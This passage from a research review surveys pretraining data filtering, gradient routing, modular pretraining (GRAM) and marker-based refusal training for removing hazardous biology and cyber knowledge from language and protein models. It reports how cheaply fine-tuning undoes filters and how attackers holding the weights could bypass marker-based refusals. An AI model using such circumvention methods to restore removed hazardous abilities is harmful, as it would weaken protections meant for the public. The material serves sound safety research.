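Rathi and Radford also tested adversarial fine-tuning by training each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many. Token removal may have done better than loss masking because masking leaves the medical words in the model's context during training.

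The fine-tuning needed to undo each method took a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models. This share fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's advantage grew with model size even though its own share also fell. A rising compute slowdown therefore does not mean that a filter is getting harder to reverse.

*DETER* found a much smaller advantage for token removal. The table shows how many PubMed tokens, in millions, were enough to return each model to the unfiltered model's level. The ratios come from unrounded figures.

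| Model parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.26 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.50 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.16 |

The ratio rises with model size, as Rathi and Radford's results would suggest, but part of the last increase may be because the filter removed 20% of tokens from the largest model's training data and 15% from the others'. The two studies also used different classifiers, thresholds and optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), so it is hard to tell why one found a ratio of about 2 and the other almost 9.

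All of these budgets are tiny in absolute terms. The largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens, and 230,000 tokens of medical papers were enough to undo the filter by this measure. One reason is that predicting PubMed papers well depends partly on their vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly. Token removal held up better on medical exam questions. When the researchers continued the attack to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, about 16 million, the model with token removal still did worse on these questions than the one with document filtering. An attacker cares more about answers than style, so tests of durability should include questions as well as loss.

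### Can the model still learn to refuse?

A model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise questions about it, which would make it hard for a developer to teach the model to refuse them. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tried them on new examples of both.

The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned poorly to tell health questions from ordinary requests and refused both almost equally often, with slightly more refusals of health questions. The team repeated the refusal training three times with different random settings.

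Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. A further test supports this. Simple probes trained on the token-filtered models' internal activity could tell medical text from other text, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but probably couldn't teach it to refuse questions about infections while still answering those about neurology.

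That weakness would matter in biology, where developers want a model to help with vaccines but not with weapons. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, report evidence that hazardous knowledge helps a model make such distinctions. They trained 24 versions of a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse hazardous biology questions, and varied how many correct answers to those questions the model saw in training. Versions that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones on virology (a moderate correlation of 0.54).

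The two findings are compatible because Rathi and Radford's models only had to tell medical requests from everyday ones. If a model needs knowledge of a topic to refuse precisely, a developer who filters biology may have to accept a model that also refuses too many harmless requests on closely related topics.

### From medicine to dangerous knowledge

Medicine is easier to filter than weapons knowledge in several respects. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in their medical tests, so the filter and the tests covered the same subject by design. They counted virology and immunology as medicine, but not psychiatry or public health. A developer filtering out dangerous knowledge has no exam syllabus to follow, and experts may disagree about which sentences in a virology paper would help an attacker.

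Medical text is also common, so the base-rate problem is milder than it would be for a rare subject such as weapons. With token filtering, each mistake removes a word instead of a document, but the problem remains.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes from existing work that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can provide durable protection, but filtering out niche scientific topics does not. It considers the question open for skills closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Medicine is an entire field, so success in filtering it out is weaker evidence that filtering would work for a narrow subject within biology.

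Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier removes text about medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model good at medicine. Some harmless-looking passages may teach a useful skill, and some medical ones may teach very little. Rathi and Radford suggest choosing tokens by their measured influence instead, which Bergson tried on a small scale. Their labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, so a company building the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to do the labelling.

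The largest uncertainty is whether the trend continues at larger scales. Assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, as in DETER, the measured models cover about a 900-fold range of compute, and the largest used about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. The models in Deep Ignorance each used about 57 times as much compute as the largest measured model. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters, trained on as many tokens as Kimi K2, would use about 24,000 times as much as the largest measured model.

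Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse at some point. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through the filter, or from a handful of documents it finds with a search tool. They think filtering would still help, because the model would have to work through the unfamiliar subject at length in its written reasoning, giving a monitor more chances to notice. A model with published weights would not offer this benefit, because nobody would be monitoring it.

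## Removable modules and marked text as alternatives to deletion

Deleting text has two weaknesses. No classifier catches every unwanted document, and a model learns from the documents it misses like any other text. Deletion also leaves every user with the same reduced model, so a vaccine researcher loses the same knowledge as an attacker. A developer could train another model on unfiltered data for trusted users, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the cost prohibitive for frontier models. O'Brien's proposal to split one model in two after mid-training would be cheaper, though the developer would still have to run two models.

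Some researchers therefore keep the unwanted text in the training data. They try either to confine what the model learns from this text to a part of the network that the developer can delete later, or to mark the text and train the model to withhold that knowledge when the mark is absent.

### Sending text to one part of the network

A training program calculates a gradient from each text, which tells it how much to change each parameter, and in which direction, to reduce the model's error. Normally every text can change the whole network. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues blocked parts of the gradient depending on the text, so that unwanted text mainly changed a reserved part of the network. The model still used the whole network to make predictions during training, and the team deleted the reserved part afterwards.

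One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The aim was to make the model forget stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. When only some of these stories were labeled, gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at other stories, especially as more text was routed. When every story was labeled correctly, filtering was the most resistant to later fine-tuning.

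Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage under poor labelling to an effect they call absorption. Labelled text builds up knowledge of the subject in the reserved part of the network. That knowledge also helps to predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In a larger model, the team routed a single token, "California", to one position in the internal activity. The words "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position, although the team had not routed them.

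The method was still crude. In a model with 700 million parameters, the team routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on papers from the WMDP collection and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. The team then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text and imitated an attacker by fine-tuning it on two of the papers. This left the loss 0.18 above its original level on the papers and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The model had lost more virology than general ability, but an attack with two documents is a very weak test.

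### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The earlier method blocked the gradient on its way back through the network, which distorted what other parameters learned and still let unwanted text change some shared ones. SGTM calculates the full gradient first and then discards the unwanted changes. In its simplest form, the rule for each parameter is:

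new value = old value − learning rate × *m* × gradient

For unwanted text, *m* is 1 in the reserved part and 0 elsewhere. SGTM also switches off the reserved part for some of the harmless text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without that part.

| Label | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently unwanted | Whole network | Reserved part |
| Confidently harmless | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
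| Uncertain or missing | Whole network | Whole network |

To measure the effect of missing labels, the team trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of these numbers leakage:

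965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

A filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These results are impressive, but Spanish is easy to isolate because it shares few words with English. The labelling errors were also random, as in Rathi and Radford's test, whereas a real classifier's errors are not.

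In a harder test, the team tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They used the topic labels that Wikipedia's own classifier gives each article. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to predict each kind of article equally well.

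| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (higher is better) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment (lower is better) | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history (lower is better) | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative values arise because the freed compute was used to train the filtered models on additional general articles. An effective compute slowdown of 95% is a factor of 20 and one of 99% is a factor of about 100, so SGTM removed much more biology than either filter. But its penalty in neighbouring subjects was more than five times the weak filter's. A developer who could accept the weak filter's result on biology would get a better model by deleting the articles. Shilov and colleagues prefer the stronger removal because larger models may learn a lot from the few texts that a filter misses.

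SGTM withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering. Both the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model reached the unfiltered model's level after 92 million tokens of biology text. The weakly filtered model took 85 million tokens, and the model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, took 13 million.

In principle, the developer could offer trusted users the full model, with its reserved part intact. But in the main Wikipedia experiment, the full model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%, presumably because such a small part of the network had learned the subject. Reserving a larger part and letting biology text change some shared parameters reduced this penalty to 30%, but deleting the reserved part then removed less biology, with a penalty of 88% instead of 99%.

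### GRAM gives each subject its own module

SGTM separates one subject from everything else. In July 2026, researchers at the company AE Studio and Anthropic extended the idea to several subjects that a developer can switch on and off independently. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM. Their main experiment used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. It worked as follows:

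1. Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons, which the team calls the core. Before training, they added four small modules beside it, one for each subject and each a tenth as wide as the core.
2. On virology text, the model used the core and the virology module. The module learned from all of this text, while the core and the other shared parameters learned from about half of it.
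3. On general text, the core and the other shared parameters always learned. About a fifth of the time, the team also switched on one module at random and let it learn, so that the model would work equally well with or without its modules.
4. At deployment, the developer keeps the modules a user is allowed to have and removes the others.

The output of each block is a sum:

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ × virology(*x*) + *m*₂ × cybersecurity(*x*) + *m*₃ × nuclear(*x*) + *m*₄ × code(*x*)

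Here *x* is the input to the block, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model: one with no modules, four with one, six with two, four with three and one with all four. A fifth module would double the number to 32.

How cleanly the knowledge separates depends on how much of the subject text the core learns from. A small experiment with children's stories scored the model using compute ratios. A ratio of 0.69 on a topic means that the model predicts it as well as an ordinary model trained on all the data did after 69% of its training. When the core learned from all of the subject text instead of none, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics the model was meant to keep, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics.

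### How close GRAM comes to filtering

In the main comparison on children's stories, GRAM closely matched separate models trained on filtered data, scoring 0.95 on retained topics (compared with 0.96 for filtering) and 0.77 on removed topics (compared with 0.78). Neither method removed much of the model's ability on the removed topics, probably because a story about aliens is written much like any other story. The result is evidence that GRAM has similar effects to filtering, but not that it can keep a model from learning a topic.

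The test on real subjects used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each subject. Roland and colleagues concentrated on the five versions with at most one module on. On average, GRAM did about as well as filtering did on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. They also tested the version with all four modules on, which was as good at virology as the version with only the virology module on, even though the model had never trained with all four on together.

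The team then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and compared the version that kept only virology with a model trained on general text and virology. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew. Roland and colleagues caution in a post about the work that this ratio is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects.

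The result for retained knowledge at 5 billion parameters is unreliable. In the smaller models, a flaw in how the program combined gradients let general text dilute what the modules learned, and the team compensated by showing the model the subject text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters they fixed the flaw but kept the extra repetition, which inflated GRAM's virology score. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, without the extra repetition, the fix raised the score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. The team also did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes.

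To test resistance to fine-tuning, the team trained each model on about 500,000 tokens from each removed subject, with up to 200 passes through the text. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while an unlearning method called MaxEnt lost most of its effect. Larger models recovered less of the missing knowledge, but this is partly because the fine-tuning text was smaller relative to their training data. It was equivalent to about 22% of the subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. The main attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, and it is unknown how well GRAM would resist an attacker with that much text.

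GRAM showed its clearest advantage when the team hid half of the labels. On unlabelled text, they kept every module on and let the whole network learn. After all modules were removed, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while a filter that treated unlabelled text as harmless scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the filter 0.99. These results agree with the absorption effect in the earlier studies, but the team again hid labels at random, and they list labelling errors that follow a pattern as an open question.

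Anthropic said it had not used GRAM in any production model and was not sure it ever would. The scores all measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a task. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would persist after post-training. The largest model used only about an eighth as much compute as a *Deep Ignorance* model.

### Marking hazardous sentences

Lee, Han and Yun instead leave the knowledge in the model, because they found that it helps with precise refusals. Their method, Token Inoculation, starts from a finished model and has two stages.

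In the first, Lee and colleagues continued training on 5,000 of the WMDP papers, mixed with Wikipedia text. A program compared each sentence with two sets of keywords, one about manipulating organisms and one about clinical care. If a sentence was close enough to the first set, the program put a marker token in front of it. At the threshold they chose, this marked 40.5% of the sentences. The model learned from the marked sentences as usual, but they excluded the marker from the loss so that the model would not learn to produce it.

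In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker in front of each correct answer, and on 500 of the same questions with no marker and a refusal. The model learned to answer only when the marker stands at the start of its own reply, and to refuse otherwise. At deployment, the developer's servers never insert the marker. Users can't get the answers by typing the marker into their question, which slightly increased refusals in the team's test.

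A 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its average on selected MMLU subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a score below the 25% expected from guessing doesn't mean that the model had lost the knowledge. Ordinary refusal training reduced the WMDP score further, to 1.9%, but cut the MMLU average to 47.9% because the model refused many harmless questions.

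RMU's two multiple-choice scores, 22.9% and 72.7%, were similar to Token Inoculation's, but the methods differed more when the models had to write out their answers. Language-model judges found potentially usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers and 6.9% of the Token Inoculation model's, compared with 45.0% for the original model. An attempted answer can reveal something useful even when it is wrong, which a refusal does not. But the Token Inoculation model refused 30% of the questions in MMLU's virology section, which would frustrate a virology student.

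The drawback of Token Inoculation is that all the knowledge stays in the weights. Lee and colleagues assume that users reach the model only through the developer's servers, and exclude attackers who have the weights. Such an attacker could insert the marker where the servers would have put it, or fine-tune the refusals away. Token Inoculation is therefore an alternative to refusal training for closed models, but does not replace filtering for open ones.

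### The labels and the costs

None of these methods spares a developer the work of deciding which text is hazardous.

| Method | Labels it needs | Training it needs | Knowledge left if the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Unwanted or harmless, for each document or token | A full run for each version | What the filter missed |
| SGTM | Unwanted, harmless or uncertain | One full run for two versions | Little, if the developer deletes the reserved part first |
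| GRAM | A subject for each text | One full run for all versions | Little, if the developer deletes the modules first |
| Token Inoculation | A hazard score for each sentence | A short addition to a finished model | All of it |

A classifier built for deletion could supply most of these labels if it saved its scores instead of discarding text. SGTM would need two thresholds, one above which text can confidently be labeled unwanted and another below which it can confidently be labeled harmless. GRAM would need a classifier that also distinguishes subjects.

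In the GRAM experiments, Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source instead of using such a classifier, so papers from a virology collection counted as virology and everything in FineWeb-Edu counted as general text. Rathi and Radford found some medical content in about 77% of FineWeb-Edu's documents, so the core probably learned some virology from them. The filtered models trained on the same web text, so this doesn't make the comparison with filtering unfair. But a developer who wanted to remove virology thoroughly would have to label the web pages too.

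GRAM saves the most when a developer wants many versions of a model. Training five separate filtered models costs five times as much as training one, and training all 16 combinations costs 16 times as much. GRAM produces all of them from one training run, though the model has about 25% more parameters if every module is kept. The developer would still have to test each version it planned to offer.

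A form of filtering that uses less compute comes close to GRAM. The team trained one model on general text alone, then added a small set of extra parameters, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. With complete labels, this matched GRAM for the same compute. It did worse when several adapters were on at once, and with half the labels missing it removed no more than ordinary filtering did. A developer with good labels who needs only one subject at a time might prefer adapters because they are simpler to build into an existing training process. A developer who plans to publish a single reduced model doesn't need extra versions, and if the labels are accurate, deletion is simpler still.

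## Protein and genome models trained without viral sequences

A biological foundation model learns from DNA, RNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next or missing letter (a nucleotide in DNA or RNA, an amino acid in a protein). Public databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can filter by species label instead of using a classifier to flag harmful documents.

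Developers usually publish the weights of these models, which rules out monitoring, and filtering has become their preferred safeguard.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes Evo 2, a genome model whose largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides. The team left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to publish the model without spreading the ability to design or manipulate viruses that cause human disease.

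In the developers' tests, Evo 2 had a high perplexity on the excluded genomes. Its predictions of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when the team tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. They published the weights, the code and the training data.

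ESM3-open is a protein model trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

### How well Evo 2's exclusion holds

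In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, Princeton University and other institutions tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They measured how well it predicts the genomes of viruses that infect humans, how well it ranks mutations in viral proteins by their effect, and how well its internal activity predicts the virulence of influenza strains in mice.

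For the genome test, the team fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one species of a genus, a group of closely related species. After 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours on one H100 processor, the model predicted the omitted species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. A second genus gave the same result. Fine-tuning helped much less when the omitted viruses were more distantly related to those in the training data. When the team left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20% in one family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

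The mutation test uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the same order as the laboratory measurements and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Fine-tuning for 28.9 H100 hours raised Evo 2's average from 0.034 to 0.164. This is close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model trained without a virus filter, but *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* reports that ESM-2 predicts the effects of mutations less well in viral proteins than in proteins from cells. Wei, Siegel and Henderson's summary of the work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describes a correlation of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable malicious use.

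Wei and colleagues also trained linear probes on the internal activity of the original Evo 2, without fine-tuning it, to look for knowledge the model already had. The probes reached a correlation of 0.159 on mutations and 0.46 on virulence. The team concludes that Evo 2 had probably learned harmful knowledge despite the filter.

However, a probe also learns from its own training examples, which in the mutation test were 5,600 measurements from the same datasets as the test questions. As a control, the team probed Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 52.8% higher than Llama on mutations and 77% higher on virulence, which puts Llama's scores at about 0.10 and 0.26. Llama therefore scored more than half as high as Evo 2 on both tests. The remaining difference is evidence that Evo 2 had learned something relevant, but much less than its raw scores suggest.

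Fine-tuning on influenza genomes sharply reduced perplexity but raised the best virulence score by only about 5%. High perplexity, one of the developers' main checks, is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks other abilities. The study also had no version of Evo 2 trained with the missing viruses, so it could not measure how much ability the filter had removed.

### Protein models trained at four levels of filtering

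In October 2026, a team that included the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford supplied such a comparison for proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained 23 models from scratch with the design of ESM-2. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. The unfiltered data contained 49.5 million proteins, each representing a cluster of similar ones. The team compared four filters:

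| What the filter removes | Proteins removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

They tested how well the models filled in hidden amino acids, ranked mutations, and predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The next table shows the results of the first two tests on viral proteins. A higher loss is worse, and a rise of 0.173 raises perplexity by about 19%.

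| Parameters | Rise in loss, all viruses removed | Further rise, similar proteins also removed | Change in mutation score, all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

The changes in mutation score are statistically significant only for the two largest models. On the folding test, removing all viruses from the training data lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.6 points for the model with 150 million parameters and 2.8 points for the one with 3 billion.

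Stricter filters raised the loss more, but not in proportion to the number of proteins they removed. At 650 million parameters, the strictest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest one but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much (0.161 compared with 0.102). The narrower filters mostly affected only the virus families they removed. A developer worried about a few families could therefore remove only those, but should not expect protection against the rest.

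Removing all viral sequences from the training data did little harm to performance on non-viral proteins. The loss on these proteins changed by at most 0.008 at any model size, and their mutation scores were nearly identical. On the folding test, precision for them rose at three of the five sizes, by 0.6 to 0.7 points at the two largest. This is a much better trade-off than most text filters achieve, probably because viral proteins make up under 1% of the data and add little to what the model learns about other proteins.

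Filtering affected some virus families much more than others. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 78% of the rise in loss in the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viruses, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. They are also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation scores fell. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so they had the most performance to lose on that family. For influenza A, the rise in loss at 650 million parameters was only 0.008. A good average result across viral proteins could therefore mislead a developer whose main concern was influenza.

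### Recovery cost

To find out how durable the filters were, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral proteins. They define recovery cost as the computing needed until a filtered model first matches the unfiltered model of the same size on a given test. They count it as:

operations = (6*N* + 12*Lsd*) × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *L* the number of layers, *s* the maximum sequence length, *d* the model's width and *D* the number of fine-tuning tokens. The first term is the usual estimate of training compute, and the second adds the compute for comparing positions within a sequence. The team scored most models every 500 steps, so each compute estimate is a range between the last checkpoint that fell short and the first that succeeded.

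The table shows the compute needed to restore the loss on viruses that infect bacteria and on unclassified viruses, after the strictest filter. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. The token counts follow from the formula.

| Parameters | Recovery cost, exaFLOPs | Fine-tuning tokens, billions | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 | 0.29–0.33% |
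| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 | 0.25–0.42% |

The two smallest models recovered before the first checkpoint. Even the highest figure is small in money. An H100 can perform up to 989 × 10¹² operations per second, and the team assumes that fine-tuning achieves 34% of this at a price of $4 an hour:

24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,400 seconds, or 19.8 hours, or $79

Fine-tuning restored the largest model's mutation scores with only 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs of compute. At 650 million parameters, it also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. This increase was larger than the one from filtering, but far smaller than the loss gap of about 0.4 that fine-tuning closed on viral proteins.

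These prices leave out the work of finding suitable data. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues expected a shortage of good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. Most viral protein sequences are public, so someone attacking a protein model would have much less trouble finding data. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Their price estimate may also be too high, because they tried only one kind of attack and cheaper ones may exist.

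Fine-tuning on harmless data can also restore some of the ability. The team trained the strictly filtered 3-billion-parameter model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins only. Its average score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead.

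### Does the scaling result agree with the one for text?

In the protein study, as in Rathi and Radford's work on text, filtering did more damage to larger models. In both cases, this appears to be because unfiltered models improve faster with size on the removed subject. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered protein models gained 0.196 on viral mutations, while the models trained without viruses gained 0.071. On non-viral mutations, both gained about 0.23.

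The studies seem to disagree about how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, whereas Maiwald and colleagues report that the share grew with size in protein models. The protein team had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. Larger models did improve more with each fine-tuning step, but they also had a larger gap to close, which the team found mattered more.

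Part of the disagreement may come from how much pretraining data the models received. The protein models were all trained on the same number of tokens, while researchers who study text often train larger models on more. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the parameter count grew 4.3 times and the number of tokens needed for recovery grew 2.3 to 4 times. If pretraining data had grown in proportion to parameters, the tokens needed for recovery would have fallen as a share of that data here too.

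The evidence for the largest model is also mixed. In the table, its range of fine-tuning tokens overlaps with that of the 650-million-parameter model, so it may have needed more computing only because a larger model uses more for each token. The mutation test gives clearer support because, by the same formula, the largest model needed between 262 and 393 million tokens to recover, while the 650-million-parameter model needed between 131 and 262 million.

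The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and stopped at 150,000 steps, whereas the original ESM-2 trained for 500,000. The effect of filtering was still growing at that point, so longer training would probably have increased the damage, but nobody has tested how it would change the effort needed to reverse it.

### Why a clean label does not guarantee a clean removal

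Even species labels need some checking. When Maiwald and colleagues matched official lists of dangerous pathogens to the database, they had to add nine entries by hand. They also found three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record.

A larger problem is that a label records only a sequence's source, and a model can learn the same patterns from similar sequences with other sources. The two strictest filters in the protein study show the size of this effect. Removing similar non-viral proteins along with the viral ones made almost no difference to the smallest model, but it accounted for a third of the total rise in loss in the largest. Larger models therefore seem to learn more about viruses from the related proteins that filtering by label leaves in the training data.

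In the two largest model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of whether a mutation makes a viral protein unstable less than predictions of how it affects the virus's fitness. The physics of folding is the same in every organism, so a model can still learn it from non-viral proteins.

Genome models may face a further difficulty, because animals and plants carry remnants of ancient viruses in their DNA. Evo 2's data includes almost 7 trillion nucleotides from eukaryotic genomes. *ViroBench* (2026), which tests how well genome models classify viruses and their hosts, found that AIDO.DNA-7B was highly competitive although its training data contained no viral sequences, and attributes this to viral remnants in host genomes. The larger Evo 2 also rivalled models specialised in viruses.

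The explanation is plausible but untested, and classifying a virus may require only broad statistical patterns. BLAST, a standard program that searches for similar sequences, beat some of the models on certain tasks. The protein study also gives a reason for caution, because filtering damaged the predictions for retroviruses most. Retroviruses insert their genes into the DNA of their hosts, so remnants should help a model most with this family. Collections of known proteins may, however, contain fewer such remnants than whole genomes do.

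A developer can catch related sequences by filtering on similarity as well as labels, but then has to choose a threshold again. Maiwald and colleagues removed proteins that matched a viral one at 30% or more of their positions. This removed 1.93 million non-viral proteins, more than four for every viral one, with almost no measurable loss of performance on the other tasks. For a genome model, the developer would have to find viral remnants within host genomes and cut them out without damaging the surrounding sequence.

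## Kimi K3.1 Pro and what developers disclose about filters in released models

In October 2026, Moonshot AI filtered hacking material out of the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, and published a test score with and without the filter. It could not rely on database labels, as Maiwald and colleagues did when they filtered proteins by species, because computer code has no label that separates attack from defence.

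### What Moonshot removed, and when

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. As this training increased, the model became steadily better at finding software flaws and using them to make programs do what an attacker wants. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training text and security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. The company removed both and kept general coding tasks.

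Moonshot probably applied the filter too late to affect much of what the model knew. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and Moonshot's launch post for *Kimi K3* doesn't mention removing any cyber data, so K3.1 Pro presumably inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was much less effective when it started late. Moonshot's filter could slow further gains in hacking skill, but it was unlikely to remove the skill the model already had.

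### A difference of perhaps two tasks

Moonshot measured the filter's effect with its own test, in which models try to exploit recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. According to Maier, each task gives the model the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. The model has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

The scores below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and from ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, which reproduces a longer table of results. The last column is an inference.

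| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filter | 90.5% | 19 |

All five scores are multiples of 1/21, rounded to one decimal place. If each task counts as either solved or unsolved, and the test has fewer than 200 tasks, the number of tasks must be 21 or a multiple of 21. With 21 tasks, the filtered model solved two fewer than the unfiltered one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 42 tasks, it solved four fewer.

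If the effect is real, it is small compared with the model's overall improvement. On a 21-task test, the unfiltered version solved 12 more tasks than K3, and the filtered version solved 10 more. The filter would therefore have prevented about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot announced K3 and K3.1 Pro about 100 days apart, so at a steady rate of progress the filter would have set the company back by about 16 days. This estimate is crude and probably too low, because the last few tasks on a test are usually the hardest.

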